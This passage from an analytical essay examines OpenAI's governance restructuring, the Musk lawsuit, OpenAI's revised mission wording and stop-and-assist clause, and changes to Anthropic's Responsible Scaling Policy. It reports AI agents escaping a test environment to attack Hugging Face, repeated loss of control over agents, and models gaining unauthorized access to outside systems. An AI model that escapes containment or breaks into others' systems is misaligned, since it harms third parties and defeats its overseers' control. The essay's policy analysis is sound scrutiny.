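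California requires OpenAI to publish its Charter. Delaware went further: under its terms, the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, which comes closer to a duty to follow them.

Critics disagreed about how much the officials had won. Not For Private Gain judged the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but a significant downgrade from what came before. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit".

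### The first year under the agreement

Kolter's 2026 testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit provided some evidence against Weissman's view. He said that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that he had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this encouraging but pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew which models he meant or why the committee had acted.

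A much harder test came that summer, when OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that agents running on models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 and decided there was no need to stop them. After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company fixed it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

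OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' interests when making choices like these. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier escapes. It found no sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had its own staff to oversee the company, although the Foundation had been hiring people to give away money. The Foundation also had no chief executive. OpenAI did say the committee would oversee the investigation into the attack.

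As of early September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation hadn't named its second separate director. In July it had added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on both boards. On September 9, it announced that Paul Christiano, who had once led OpenAI's alignment research and later headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, was joining its board. He sits only on the Foundation's board, so his appointment satisfied the condition about six weeks before the deadline.

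*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal, credited OpenAI with meeting the minimum requirements on nonprofit control "but not the intent". Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still served on both boards. The critics also dismissed Christiano's appointment as public relations after the Hugging Face attack. The timing does suggest that the attack influenced the appointment. But whatever the reason for choosing him, a director with his background can ask questions about a dangerous model that a bank executive might not think of.

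OpenAI's record so far is better on conditions that anyone can check. Outsiders can count the directors on a board, but they can't see whether a director thought about the share price before approving a test. OpenAI's annual report will help only if it describes particular decisions. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose when the committee had used its powers and what resources the committee had.

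California Attorney General Bonta's office has meanwhile sued both the Foundation and the company over the attack. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the office alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, broke its own internal policies, and has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's heading cites California's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the memorandum. The state's lawyers may have considered the memorandum too weak for the purpose, or preferred statutes that carry civil penalties.

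### Musk v. Altman

While the attorneys general negotiated, Musk asked a court to rule on the change of form. He filed his federal suit in August 2024, claiming that the $38 million he had donated was held in a charitable trust and that Altman and Brockman had breached it. According to OPB, he accused them of shifting OpenAI into making money behind his back. He also accused Microsoft of helping. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

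OpenAI's lawyer Eddy denied that there was any promise to stay a nonprofit or any conditions on Musk's gifts, and argued that Musk had joined many discussions about a for-profit subsidiary before leaving, Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

The founders' own writings partly support each side. In September 2017 Musk emailed the others that they should either leave and start their own company or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop funding them until they committed to staying. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. His reply gives Musk some support, but it wasn't a promise to keep that structure. Molo also questioned Brockman about an early journal entry, which described setting up a for-profit company without Musk as "morally bankrupt". The entry suggests that Brockman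 felt he owed Musk something, but it doesn't show that he owed the public a nonprofit.

On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide any of this. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI argued that any harm had happened before 2021, outside the three-year limit. Musk's direct donations had ended in 2017, and OpenAI had created the for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete until 2023, when he said a $10 billion investment by Microsoft ended the profit caps. Not For Private Gain dates the end of the caps to the 2025 restructuring. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding.

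The jurors answered only the questions about timing, as the verdict form shows (The Decoder, 2026). OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, nevertheless called the decision "substantive" and told reporters, incorrectly, that the jurors had found Musk's claims to be "stories, not facts". Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that the appeal might be difficult, according to Fortune. A second phase of the trial, on Musk's antitrust claims, was still possible, but *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that the testimony about fierce competition in AI wouldn't make those claims any easier to prove.

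The finding about timing creates a problem for anyone who donates to a cause because of its legal form, since that form can change in steps, as OpenAI's did. A donor who sued in 2019 would have been told that nothing had been taken from the charity, because the nonprofit was still in charge and investors' returns were capped. A donor who waits until the caps are gone may be told that the time limit for suing began in 2019.

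### How the stated mission moved

OpenAI's tax filings cast doubt on whether its ends stayed the same while its legal form changed. The argument that the nonprofit form was merely a means depends on that assumption. American charities describe their mission each year on a federal form, and the tax authorities can use the description to judge whether a charity still qualifies for its tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, extracted the wording from OpenAI's filings for every year from 2016 to 2024.

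| Tax year | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any need for financial return |
| 2018 | Dropped building AI "as part of a larger community" and openly sharing its plans |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Made its mission to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence"; replaced helping the world build safe AI with developing and deploying it itself |
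| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cut everything except ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

The removal of "safely" from the last version got the most attention. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed it, argued that it would now be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety, since neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it. OpenAI had used "safely" only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, not in every earlier filing, as Gioino wrote. But every earlier version since 2016 had referred to "safe AI technology", so the 2024 filing, which became public in November 2025, was the first without any mention of safety.

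OpenAI said it had rephrased the mission and still planned to pursue it mainly by building safe AGI, so that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". This explanation has some merit, because the sentence in the 2024 filing is almost the one OpenAI had put in its Charter in 2018. For six years the organization had one mission on its website and a longer one on its tax forms, and in 2024 it kept the shorter one. Removing the word probably also matters less in law than Ebrahim feared. The Delaware Department of Justice described the nonprofit's mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, and safety is the only subject on which the company's directors may not consider profit.

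Other edits changed the mission more. In 2016 OpenAI aimed to advance AI in the way *most likely* to benefit humanity, so it would fail if it did some good but another approach would have done more. From 2021 on, the mission required only that AI benefit humanity. In 2024 OpenAI also dropped the aim of distributing the benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. The phrase "all of humanity" covers everyone but doesn't require anything like equal shares.

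The founders had also written a means into the mission statement. OpenAI called itself "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in every filing through 2023, more than four years after it had taken on investors who expected a return. Nobody made it correct the statement or live up to it. OpenAI later deleted the phrase, which made the filing more accurate.

One of the 2024 changes to OpenAI's mission statement favors its critics. From 2021 to 2023, the stated mission was to build the technology. The current version fits the reading that Not for Private Gain had argued for, in which OpenAI could succeed without building AGI itself.

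OpenAI's legal purpose also changed. The specific purpose in its 2015 certificate was to fund work on AI technology, with no mention of AGI. By 2025, the purpose stated in the certificate was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. Even a regulator can lose track of the earlier text. The Delaware announcement attributes the newer mission to OpenAI's founding.

### An outdated means or a safeguard

OpenAI's defenders say the nonprofit form became an outdated means of pursuing its mission once research needed large amounts of capital, while its critics say the form safeguarded that mission. Both are partly right, because "the nonprofit form" covered three separate arrangements: a ban on investors, a cap on their returns, and control by a charity.

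OpenAI dropped its ban on investors first, and the argument from capital is strongest for that change. Donations of $130 million could not have paid for the systems OpenAI went on to build. Even with investors, it still needs more money. When OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, the analyst Nate Elliott told Fortune (2026) that it had few other places to find the "enormous capital" it needed. The argument depends on a premise in OpenAI's Charter, that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society. Someone who rejects that premise can answer that a small charity doing safety research would have served the mission without needing billions. But if the premise is right, OpenAI had to take investment.

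The removal of the caps is harder to judge. Investors in 2024 made it a condition of their funding, and OpenAI may not have been able to raise as much with the caps in place. But it never had to show the public that it had tried. The caps would also have cost investors money only if OpenAI succeeded beyond anything they had experienced, so their refusal to accept caps suggests that some of them took that possibility seriously.

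OpenAI evidently didn't need to end its nonprofit's control in order to raise capital. In December 2024 it presented ending that control as part of what the company needed to grow. Five months later, under pressure from two state attorneys general, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and it has since become more valuable and prepared to go public. If the attorneys general had accepted the original argument, the public would have lost the safety committee's veto unnecessarily.

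Still, nonprofit control was a poor safeguard in some ways. OpenAI made all the edits to the mission's wording in its tax filings while a nonprofit was in charge. Nonprofit control also didn't let the board dismiss a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep, and as far as anyone outside knows, it didn't prevent the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack. It did give Jennings and Bonta, who supervise charities, a legal reason to intervene. If OpenAI had started as an ordinary company, they would have had no restructuring to object to and no concessions to extract. The founders don't seem to have chosen the nonprofit form to allow such intervention.

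The planned listing will put more pressure on the arrangement. That July, a commentary in Fortune (2026) warned that many investors would be surprised to learn that a nonprofit controls the company through a special share, and urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to delay the listing until OpenAI had disclosed the risks. Weissman had called this control illusory, and if he was right, investors have little to fear from it. OpenAI has a strong reason to reassure them of that. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that the Foundation will keep its Class N powers, and the safety committee its contractual rights, after the shares begin trading.

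## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival

The most demanding promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter is to "stop competing with and start assisting" a responsible rival that is about to build AGI first. Not For Private Gain calls this the stop-and-assist commitment. It makes sense as a means only if OpenAI's end is a good outcome for everyone, because a company that existed to build AGI itself would have no reason to make such a promise.

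### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI put the clause under the heading "Long-term safety" and said it feared late-stage development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Bostrom warned of this race, in which a laboratory that stops to run safety tests may lose its lead. If its closest rival drops out, the leader has time for the tests. If the rival also lends its researchers and computers, the leader extends its lead over the remaining laboratories.

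The promise can work only if the leading laboratory knows in advance that OpenAI will drop out. If it expects OpenAI to keep racing, it will hurry, whatever OpenAI privately intends. The details of the promise therefore matter a good deal, and OpenAI gave very few.

The promise applies only to another project that is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". OpenAI defined neither term and didn't say who would decide whether a project qualifies. By default OpenAI would decide, and finding that a rival qualifies could end OpenAI's own business.

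The project must also come close to building AGI "before we do". OpenAI's definition of AGI is less measurable than it sounds, because OpenAI didn't say whether "economically valuable work" includes physical work, or whether a system counts as soon as it could do the work or only once employers rely on it.

OpenAI came closest to setting a threshold when it gave an example of a trigger, a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Using a forecast makes sense, because by the time AGI exists it is too late to slow down. But a forecast is an opinion, and OpenAI didn't say whose would count. It also didn't commit to those odds, writing only that a typical condition "might be" something like this.

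OpenAI left the remaining details to "case-by-case agreements". Assisting could mean lending a few safety researchers, handing over data centers, or merging. Stopping could mean only that OpenAI trains no more frontier models, or that it also withdraws ChatGPT. The rival would have to accept the terms, and competition regulators would probably examine a deal between two of the largest AI companies. Helping the leader extend its lead might also conflict with OpenAI's promise elsewhere in the Charter to avoid enabling uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power".

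The 2025 restructuring left it legally uncertain whether directors may weigh shareholders' interests when deciding whether to step aside. OpenAI's directors must disregard those interests on safety and security questions but not on others, and few decisions would cost shareholders more than stepping aside. The clause's heading supports treating it as a safety question. But Not For Private Gain pointed out in November 2025 that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

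### The approach to Anthropic in November 2023

OpenAI has considered joining forces with a rival at least once. After the board dismissed Altman, it asked Dario Amodei to replace him and raised the possibility of a merger with Anthropic. Amodei declined both, according to two people cited in TechCentral's *OpenAI board 'approached Anthropic CEO about merger'* (2023).

Ilya Sutskever later gave attorneys a somewhat different account. He recalled that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about a merger, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. He blamed the collapse of the talks on "practical obstacles", a phrase Marketing AI Institute took to mean the two companies' complicated agreements with investors. He also said that Helen Toner, then a director, had suggested the merger, which she publicly disputed. In May 2026,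 Sutskever testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit and confirmed that the talks had taken place, according to 93.5 The Lloyd.

These accounts don't show that the directors were acting on the Charter, and the circumstances fit the clause poorly. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that spring and was widely thought to be ahead of Anthropic. The board also urgently needed a chief executive. Still, a merger would have served the clause's purpose by turning two competitors into one company. If agreements with investors did stop it, that obstacle would be much larger for OpenAI today.

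OpenAI's December 2024 restructuring plan didn't mention the Charter, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the new company adopt it. Not For Private Gain quotes an attorney in the Delaware office as calling the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". During the restructuring, the group asked OpenAI how it would carry out the stop-and-assist commitment. In September 2026, it asked the company to confirm in its first annual report that it was still committed, and wrote that OpenAI had given "little public indication" of how it regarded the obligation.

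### Whether a rival has met the condition

The case that the trigger has been met relies mostly on statements by OpenAI's leaders. In August 2026 Altman told an interviewer that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain. On September 3 Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (quoted by Tech Trenches). If they are right, any laboratory less than about two years behind OpenAI, a group that surely includes Anthropic, probably has a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years.

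Anthropic is also the most obvious candidate for a "safety-conscious" project. On November 30 it said it was delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

Some Anthropic staff would dispute the label. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left in September, wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly", and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, have gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. OpenAI could easily find a reason to judge Anthropic insufficiently careful.

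People also disagree about whether AGI, as the Charter defines it, is near. Tech Trenches objected that OpenAI supports its claims for GPT-6 Astra with scores on closed problems, such as 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics test, while the Charter's definition concerns economically valuable work. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November partly answers this objection, because the problem was unsolved, but a system that can prove famous theorems may still be unable to do most people's jobs.

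Until recently, the definition of AGI also mattered to Microsoft, which was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. That provision appeared to end on April 27, 2026, according to Willison (2026). The Charter is now one of the few things that would oblige OpenAI to act if it decided that AGI was close.

I think at least one rival has probably met the two-year odds. The words "before we do" are the bigger obstacle. If Brockman is right, OpenAI got there first and the promise doesn't require it to help anyone, so the promise gets weaker as OpenAI's leaders become more optimistic about their own models. The promise also doesn't cover a tie. If OpenAI and Anthropic are level, neither can slow down without falling behind, which is the danger the clause was written to prevent.

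The clause also suits a race between two laboratories better than the present one. Google and the Chinese developers would keep competing even if OpenAI withdrew to assist Anthropic. Anthropic would gain from OpenAI's computers and staff, but whether it then slowed down would depend on its lead over the others.

### The April 2026 principles

On April 26, 2026, Altman published "Our principles", which sets out five principles for pursuing the same mission. Under *democratization*, he warns about concentrated power and adds that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not only by AI laboratories. *Empowerment* means giving users wide latitude while erring on the side of caution when the risks are uncertain. *Universal prosperity* requires cheap access to AI and a lot of infrastructure, which is Altman's explanation for why OpenAI buys so much computing power on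 relatively small revenue. *Resilience* means working with governments and other companies against new dangers, such as AI-designed pathogens. *Adaptability* means changing position as OpenAI learns, and Altman's example is trading some empowerment for more resilience.

He doesn't mention stepping aside for a rival. The closest he comes is under resilience, where he expects periods when OpenAI must collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". OpenAI would then pause and later continue, rather than stop competing as it would under the 2018 clause.

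There is a respectable argument for dropping the clause, though Altman didn't offer it. OpenAI's threat model in 2018 was a hurried race, but by 2026 Altman worried more about who would end up holding the power. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that he wrote on his personal blog that April that AGI has a "ring of power" to it and that the answer is "for no one to have the ring". On that view, the clause has become an outdated means, because helping the leading laboratory finish first would give it that power. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) suggested a less flattering explanation for the new emphasis on power, that OpenAI was responding to political pressure and the prospect of regulation.

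OpenAI never withdrew the Charter, so Desmarais went too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The Charter, including this clause, is still on OpenAI's website, as the agreement with the California Attorney General requires. But in its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its work is "guided by five core principles", meaning Altman's rather than the Charter's. OpenAI hasn't explained which text prevails where they differ.

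The clause is a good test of the one procedural commitment in the April principles, Altman's promise to be transparent about changes to them. Under that promise, OpenAI owes the public an explanation if it has abandoned the clause, and if the clause still stands, it could say so in one sentence. The California agreement doesn't require OpenAI to clarify. It identifies the Charter by its web address, and edits to the Charter aren't among the changes that require 21 days' notice to the Attorney General.

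### The November 2026 proposal for shared limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed another way to prevent a reckless race. They want the leading laboratories to agree to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but that a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

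They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before.

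A perplexity score is easier to check than the Charter's condition, "close to building AGI". But laboratories could compare scores only if they tested their models on the same text and no model had seen that text in training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, while much of the danger comes from what a model does with tools and time. Two models with equal scores could differ widely in their ability to break into a computer network. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which a perplexity score doesn't directly measure either.

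The proposal has the same purpose as the 2018 clause, but OpenAI would give up far less. Under the clause, OpenAI gives up its place in the race, while under shared limits every laboratory keeps its place and all of them slow down. OpenAI argues that without shared rules cautious laboratories fall behind, and says that its own pause in training in September came "at a real competitive cost". Pachocki had made a similar case that month. As summarized by Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, he said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, but that it couldn't solve the problem alone and that enforcing safety standards required international coordination. The argument is strong, especially with so many competitors, but a promise that depends on everyone else's agreement lets each laboratory keep going until the last one signs.

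Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, without naming a body that could decide. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to commit to the same. That is a strong statement about ends, but it gives outsiders no way to tell when OpenAI has broken it.

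OpenAI could begin with a smaller step, such as an agreement with Anthropic that neither company will train its next model until both have passed the same security review. Anthropic had announced its delay only hours earlier, and the Charter already provides for "case-by-case agreements" with a safety-conscious rival. This would commit OpenAI to much less than stopping and assisting, but it would cover the case of a tie, which OpenAI left out in 2018.

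## Anthropic's pledge to pause training

Anthropic once made a more precise promise to slow down than the one in OpenAI's Charter. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on September 19, 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. The pledge specified tests that would trigger a pause and a condition for resuming. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 but delayed the training of its next model nine months later.

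### How the 2023 policy worked

The policy covered catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as cases where an AI model directly causes harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered harmless systems such as a chess program. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model could reach ASL-3 in either of two ways. It could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or it could pass half of a set of tests for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

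Each level had two sets of safeguards. To keep training, Anthropic needed containment measures, which protected the model itself, mainly from theft. Before anyone could use the model, Anthropic also needed deployment measures, which protected against misuse. At ASL-3, Anthropic had to make it unlikely that criminals or terrorists could steal the weights, and world-class experts had to try and fail to get the model to help cause a catastrophe.

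Anthropic knew that it might train past a threshold without noticing, because testing a half-trained model is slow and difficult. It therefore designed its tests to trigger early, at about a sixth of the "effective compute" at which a model would become dangerous. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. Anthropic had to run the tests each time effective compute grew fourfold. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should trigger at 100. If a model shows no warning signs at 99 units, the next test comes at 396, still well short of 600. Anthropic also had to test every three months, in case new techniques had made an existing model more capable.

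If a test triggered and the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and study the model. It could resume if the test had been set too cautiously, but only after writing new tests and updating the policy, which required the board's approval. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately and its executives would consider deleting them.

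Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It didn't think it could describe safeguards for systems that nobody had built, so it left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. In the policy itself, it described the ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints".

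### A wider escape clause

In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself one exception, writing that in an "extreme emergency" it "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a situation where a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI would help with the defense. Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

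In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic moved the exception to a footnote and made it much wider. The company now "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another leading developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, posing a serious risk to the world. The other developer no longer had to be a clearly bad actor, and catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. Anthropic also replaced the duty to consult governments first with a promise to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

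The reason for the exception changed too. In 2023 Anthropic would have loosened its rules to help stop a catastrophe, but in 2024 it would do so because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic had rejected a very similar argument in a footnote to the 2023 policy. It explained there that it would not judge its models' danger by comparison with rivals' models, since the fact that another company's model poses a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It said it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

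Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 describes eleven notable changes. The wider escape clause isn't among them.

### Tests and controls that went out of date

Most of the changes that Anthropic did list are about methods, and several are good examples of outdated means. The clearest is the sixfold safety buffer, which Anthropic replaced with a requirement to make informal forecasts because it found that nobody understood testing well enough to say how far a model was from a threshold. Anthropic had also required itself to spend about 1% of a model's training cost on bringing out the model's hidden abilities, and it replaced that figure with a duty to match the effort of a realistic attacker.

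Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. Its best tests changed so often that asking the board to approve each set had become impractical, and a fixed test might miss a new danger or raise a false alarm. Under version 2.0, the company instead had to make a positive case that a model was well short of each threshold. It also replaced its detailed lists of ASL-3 safeguards with requirements it called "more outcome-focused". For example, it had to show that its defenses would withstand persistent attempts at misuse, but it could choose the defenses. It demoted the threshold for self-copying to a "checkpoint" that would prompt further study, because it no longer believed that the abilities it had originally described would need ASL-3 protection.

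The change to the testing schedule is harder to judge. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, and that it hadn't designed the tests in one area to provide the sixfold buffer. It then extended the interval from three months to six. Its explanation, that a three-month deadline forced staff to rush, is plausible, and a three-day delay hardly matters. But an outsider who suspected the company of loosening rules for convenience would also have expected it to double a deadline it had missed.

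Two smaller revisions in 2025 raise the same difficulty. In March Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below, on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't develop in neat levels. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic was concerned about large numbers of people getting help with weapons from an unguarded model, and argued that they were more likely to bypass a model's safeguards than to receive a stolen copy. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just before activating the ASL-3 safeguards that same month.

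The move from fixed methods to outcomes made Anthropic's commitments harder to verify, even where it was right to drop the methods. Anyone with access to Anthropic's records could have checked whether it tested every three months, but deciding whether it has made a "compelling case" about a model takes expert judgment. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made that judgment.

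Even so, the pledge itself remained in place. If Anthropic had a model that needed ASL-3 security and couldn't provide it, the company would still pause the training of any model at least as capable.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended that obligation. Anthropic divided its safeguards into those it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and those it recommends for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

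For the most capable systems, Anthropic's recommendation to developers differs greatly from its own plan. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even a group backed by a major state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, monitor its internal AI development closely, and report on the results.

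| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When training must stop | Containment measures are late | Required security is late | Only in certain situations involving rivals |
| Exception for reckless rivals | Extreme emergency, in consultation with governments | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | None needed |
| How Anthropic assesses danger | Set tests every three months and at each fourfold increase in effective compute | A case that the model is well below each threshold | Risk reports every three to six months |
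| Safeguards for future models | Detailed lists | Outcomes to achieve | Arguments a developer should be able to make |

Anthropic added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out its goals for improving safety. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" but promises to grade itself on them publicly. Risk Reports describe the dangers of its models and explain whether the benefits justify them. In the current text, if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

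Anthropic's only remaining commitments to delay training, set out in an appendix, depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay training until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If one competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises only "a significant effort" to match it.

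None of this requires a delay in a close race where some developers are careful and others aren't, and Anthropic itself says the leading companies are usually close together. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival has a similar gap.

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought best. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the trust a larger role in outside reviews of the Risk Reports. Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, in July, required Anthropic to show a fully unredacted report to at least 200 staff, rather than everyone with regular clearance, but also required it to disclose when it redacts the public version.

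Versions 3.1 and 3.4 also revised the definition of "highly capable". In 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. The current threshold is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or if the rate of overall AI progress doubles and automated research is probably the cause. It isn't met if AI tools only keep progress from slowing.

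ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was much of the reason. This estimate doesn't exactly match the policy's definition, since progress on well-specified tasks may be faster than overall progress. But it is close enough that deciding whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold will require judgment, as it did under the old policy.

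### The case for dropping the pledge

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, publicly defended version 3.0. His defense and the company's explanation rely mainly on arguments about competition, incentives and feasibility.

The argument from competition, which appears in the policy itself, is that a company that pauses alone lets the least careful developers set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Karnofsky had allowed for this in an earlier essay on "if-then" commitments, which require specified safeguards once a model has a given ability. He suggested that companies include an escape clause for when a developer outside the scheme is close to building something more capable.

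This is a good argument for having an exception, but Anthropic already had one. Since 2024 the policy had let it lower its safeguards if a reckless rival crossed a threshold. Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the pledge and used the exception if that situation arose.

Karnofsky also argued that the pledge gave people at Anthropic the wrong incentives. If they declared that a model had crossed a threshold, the company would face requirements it might be unable to meet, so everyone had a reason to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. The evidence was often vague enough to allow either conclusion. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high either. The company supported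 a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Two weeks before publishing version 3.0, Anthropic judged that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

The pledge gave people a reason to deny that a model was dangerous, because admitting it would have required a pause. Dropping the pledge removes that reason, but it is a drastic solution. Anthropic could instead have let someone outside the company decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 goes a little way toward this by requiring outside review of some Risk Reports.

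Feasibility is the strongest of the three. Anthropic had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at what it called reasonable cost, but it expected the higher levels to be far more demanding. It cited the research organization RAND, which had found that security good enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". The 2024 escape clause would not have helped, because it applied only if a rival misbehaved. If Anthropic had been first to reach a level that required such security, it might have had to stop for years. It considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

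Anthropic had foreseen this problem, though. In 2023 it wrote that meeting the higher levels "may sometimes require research or technical breakthroughs", and concluded that it would pause if they didn't come. By 2026 it thought such a pause would do more harm than good, which was a bigger change than any in its opinion of the safeguards.

Anthropic had also expected that when models crossed dangerous thresholds, governments would see the evidence and impose similar rules on everyone, but it wrote that the US government had instead turned toward competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky thought there was much less political will to slow AI down than he had hoped, and that asking for too much could backfire. One critic replied that political will partly depends on what companies like Anthropic tell the public.

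### Whether people relied on the promise

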